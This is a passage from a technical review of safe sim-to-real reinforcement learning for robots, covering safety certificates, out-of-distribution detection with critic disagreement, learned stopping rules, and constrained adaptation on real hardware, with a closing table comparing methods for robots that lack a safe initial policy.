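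In the last row of the table, the weights on the runner average 0.80. Without a cap they would average exactly 1, so the cap removed a fifth of the weight. Capping can only lower the estimated cost, so it can make an unsafe policy look safe. If the loss of weight were the same at every step, the proven limit on the underestimate would be 20, four times the cost limit. The true error was probably much smaller, since most steps had zero cost, but the theorem doesn't cover these experiments as run. On the frozen lake, the paper's formula gives an allowance of 36.6 for costs after step 100, and no candidate could meet the cost limit with an allowance that large. Presumably runs there end at step 100, so the allowance is zero.

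All three tests took place in simulation. With just 20 seeds, even zero failures would show only that the failure rate is below 14%, at 95% confidence. The runner's 9.57 million steps would take 53 hours on hardware that runs at 50 steps per second.

### Recognising an unfamiliar system

A certificate covers the dynamics on the day of the test. Dejavu assumes that the dynamics don't change afterwards, but brakes, for example, wear. A designer also wants an alarm that goes off when a system differs from anything in training.

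*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* uses disagreement among several critics to detect unfamiliar conditions before deployment. Ordinary critics may happen to make similar predictions on unfamiliar data, so the method trains its critics to fit runs from the current range of simulator settings accurately and runs from a slightly wider range badly, each in a different way. Their predictions then differ more outside the range than inside it. The method sets its detection threshold from the variation in 100 runs under familiar conditions.

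The paper tests this on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. A safe default policy first made 10 runs on the real robot. When the new policy was trained with added body mass ranging from −1 to 1 kg, the critics disagreed too much on these runs, and the method blocked deployment even though the policy walked stably in simulation. After training continued on −3 to 3 kg, the disagreement fell below the threshold. The robot then walked for 60 seconds on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo with a 3 kg load, without a failure or a motor overload.

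The trial ran only the policy that had passed, so it can't show whether the veto prevented a fall. In a simulated version, deployment reward rose as disagreement fell. But the critics predict reward, and the threshold doesn't give the probability that a policy that passes will exceed a safety budget.

Checking whether the machine's parameters seem to lie inside the range isn't enough either. The estimates of ξ for the vehicle with the half-second brake lag were ordinary in both short and long taps, so an alarm based on them would not go off.

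*Learning When to Stop* describes a policy that halts during a run when it can no longer act reliably. The learner has an expert's states and actions from the training environment, but only the expert's states from the test environment. Many policies fit the training demonstrations equally well but choose different actions elsewhere. The learner runs one of these policies, keeps a small set of the others as validators, and stops as soon as any validator would choose a different action.

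A few validators are enough because of symmetry. If K validators and one more policy come from the same distribution, each of the K + 1 is equally likely to be the first to disagree, so the chance that the extra policy disagrees strictly before all K validators is at most 1/(K + 1), however long the run. A game-theoretic argument extends this bound to every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's own. With 99 validators drawn this way, the policy fails to stop in time on at most about 1% of the recorded runs.

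The guarantee holds for any change in dynamics. It compares the learner's cost before stopping with the expert's, so it ensures safety only if the expert is safe. It doesn't count costs after the stop, which suits a vehicle that can pull over but not a robot that halts in mid-stride.

### Adapting on the real system

Another option is to let the policy change after transfer, under a constraint. Han and Feng's policy starts cautiously and relaxes as it infers what system it is in, without further training. They calibrate a schedule in simulation that sets how much of the low end of the predicted cost distribution the policy ignores after a given number of real transitions. The ignored share shrank during deployment but levelled off at about a quarter.

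Han and Feng prove that a sufficiently cautious setting exists once the policy has seen more than some minimum number of transitions. Their theorem gives no value for that minimum and no guarantee before the policy reaches it, when a new robot is most at risk. In the simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 10, their method met the limit, while SPiDR had an average cost of 11.2. In a simulated driving task with a limit of 20, the costs were 16.8 for their method, 18.5 for SPiDR and 21.6 for domain randomization.

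Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, first train a policy in simulation with a safety limit and wide randomization ranges, then measure which network weights matter most there. They continue training on the hardware with a penalty for changing those weights, so that the policy adapts to the real machine without losing its general skill. The safety limit during adaptation is a tenth of the one in simulation.

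In the hardware test, a KUKA arm had to reach four targets using two of its joints, and it incurred a safety cost when a joint reached a preset rotation limit. The arm practised on one target at a time, for 100 runs each. The transferred policy already hit the limit on some targets. Adapting it for reward alone made this worse, because the arm sped up, overshot and never recovered. Adding the safety budget brought the average cost back within the limits. Without the penalty on weight changes, the policy adapted faster but did worse on the other targets. Only the full method improved the total of reward and cost over all four.

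On a grasping task, the success rate on the real arm rose from 20% to 60% and the average collision cost fell to zero. These are averages over five seeds, so if each seed had one attempt, the number of successful grasps rose from one to three.

The arm explores during adaptation and can violate the constraint. In these tests, a violation only ended the run at a software limit, but the same learning on a walking robot would cause falls. Josifovski and colleagues also assume that the real system stays inside the randomization range, and their method cannot detect when it leaves.

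### Starting without a safe policy

A new robot may have no controller that anyone trusts, which removes much of the data these methods rely on.

| Method | What it offers a robot with no safe policy |
|---|---|
| Test in fresh simulators | A limit on the share of failing simulators, before any real run |
| Scenario approach | The same limit, if the training problem is convex |
| Sim-to-Lab-to-Real | A bound for places like the lab, if the lab reproduces the robot's dynamics |
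| SafeAPT | A careful order for the first real trials, with no guarantee for the earliest |
| Dejavu | Nothing until a first policy has passed a test on its own runs |
| Critic disagreement | Nothing until some safe default has made a few real runs |
| Learning When to Stop | A stopping rule, if a human or other expert can operate the robot |
| Han and Feng's cautious start | Lower risk at first, with no guarantee until it has enough data |
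| Constrained adaptation | A way to improve a transferred policy, with violations possible on the way |

Even the Dejavu experiments needed an initial policy. For the runner and the navigation task, Tangri and Calliess trained it in simulation with a cost limit about a tenth of the real one. They chose that limit by testing policies at the most adverse corner of the production range, which they knew because they had defined it themselves. An engineer with a new machine would not know that range, so could not run the same test.

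In the braking example, the engineer could begin at 5 m/s, from which any vehicle that brakes harder than 1.25 m/s² stops in time. With the same bets as before and an error allowance of 0.025, it takes 76 clean runs to certify that this policy overshoots at most a tenth of the time. The policy is uncertified during those runs, so their safety depends on the engineer's judgment that the brakes are at least that strong. Dejavu could then raise the mean speed in steps of 0.2 m/s, provided that speeds vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. For the vehicle with ξ = 3.5, the increases would end after about 15 steps, just short of a mean of 8.0 m/s, where a tenth of the speeds would exceed 8.37 m/s. A mean of 8.5 m/s would have passed in every simulator with ξ between 4 and 8.
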